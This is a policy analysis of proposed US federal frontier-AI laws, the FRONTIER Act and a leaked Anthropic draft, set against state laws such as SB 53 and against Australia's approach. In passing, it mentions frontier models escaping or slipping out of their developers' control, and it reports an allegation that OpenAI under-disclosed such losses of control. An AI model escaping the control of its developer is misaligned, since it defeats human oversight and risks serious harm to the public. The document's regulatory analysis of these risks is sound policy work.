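In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, auditing them or reporting incidents. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the kind of law the bill would override. Unlike the June draft, the override has no expiry date.

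In return, the bill would create federal duties that are stricter in several respects. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it hurt no one, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify. Penalties would run to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that skipped a promised test for a month could owe $30 million, while the test would cost $2 million. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and then for renewable 90-day periods. As of September, the bill had not advanced past referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

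State tort claims would probably survive. The bill lets states keep "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers, and negligence and product liability fit that description. But the bill doesn't mention tort by name. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a suit over a burst heart catheter, federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" for approved medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that a duty under tort law was such a requirement. An AI developer might similarly argue that a verdict holding it liable for not commissioning an audit imposes a state auditing rule. The claimant should win, because negligence law applies to everyone, but adding a sentence to the bill that preserves tort claims would avoid years of litigation.

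The Senate draft that would create a duty of care would also let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reported. How much the duty would help injured people depends on whether they could enforce it themselves or only the government could.

### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would override much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act would. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court.

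The court would decide without deferring to the department or any evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the court would already have to find an imminent and very serious danger. The larger problem is that getting a court decision takes time. The FRONTIER Act instead lets officials act first and defend the decision afterwards, which is safer if a model could do irreversible damage within days but easier for a government to abuse.

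Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That would protect claims for damages, but according to Hashim, the draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. A state court could still make a developer pay damages after a catastrophe but might not be able to order it to switch off the model beforehand, an order that would matter much more than damages if the harm were too large to compensate.

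Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state law, and that it wanted states to keep an important role in matters such as standards for evaluators. Hashim, though very critical, says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

### The case against new statutes

State safety laws have differed only modestly so far, which eases opponents' concern about the cost of complying with many of them. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The incident deadlines vary, but a company can build one procedure around the shortest, as predicted in JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. New York may also accept federal rules in place of its own for incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI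 models*. Several leading developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them, so SB 53 probably added little to their costs. The Illinois audits will cost more, but how much won't be clear until 2028.

The objection that statutes go out of date is stronger. All these laws treat the computing power used in training as a sign of danger, but that sign becomes less reliable as engineers learn to build equally capable models with less. California's technology department must begin reviewing the state law's definitions by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, and the European Commission can amend its threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model that fell below the thresholds. Anthropic's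 draft is even more rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Disclosure laws are less exposed to this problem than detailed technical rules because a company can update its framework as its models change. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. This fairly answers Dickinson's warning that legislators know too little to write good AI rules. The approach works only if the reports contain useful information, and California's first annual summary of incidents, which will omit company names, is not due until January 2027.

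Critics also say that existing agencies have enough power, and the events of 2026 partly support them. The FTC's investigation of AI companies and California's suit against OpenAI both rest mainly on laws that predate AI. California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53.

But those investigations followed a very public failure. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only a minority of its losses of control, which suggests that officials learned much of what they know by asking, once they had a reason to. Deception law also depends on what a company says, so a developer that never described its safety practices would be hard to sue for misdescribing them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish those descriptions, which gives deception law more statements to apply to.

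### Australia's reliance on existing law

In September 2024, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing and record-keeping, but it dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2, 2025. It planned instead to rely on existing laws, most of which apply to any technology, and on the regulators that already enforce them. It also promised A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise those regulators.

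The results so far mostly concern harm to identifiable people. In September 2025, before the plan, the Federal Court used a 2021 online safety statute to order a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of Australian women. Since March 2026, industry codes made under the same statute have required companies offering AI companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Both are successes for existing law, though the second required new rules written with AI in mind. Australia could act quickly because the 2021 statute let a regulator approve such rules without new legislation.

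Australia's approach is untested against catastrophic risk. Australian law has no equivalent of SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework, and the institute can't compel a foreign developer to hand over its test results. The institute can read the frameworks that American companies publish under Californian law, so Australia benefits from that statute even though it decided not to pass a similar one. Incident reports go to California's emergency office and are exempt from the state's public records law, so the institute can't routinely read them.
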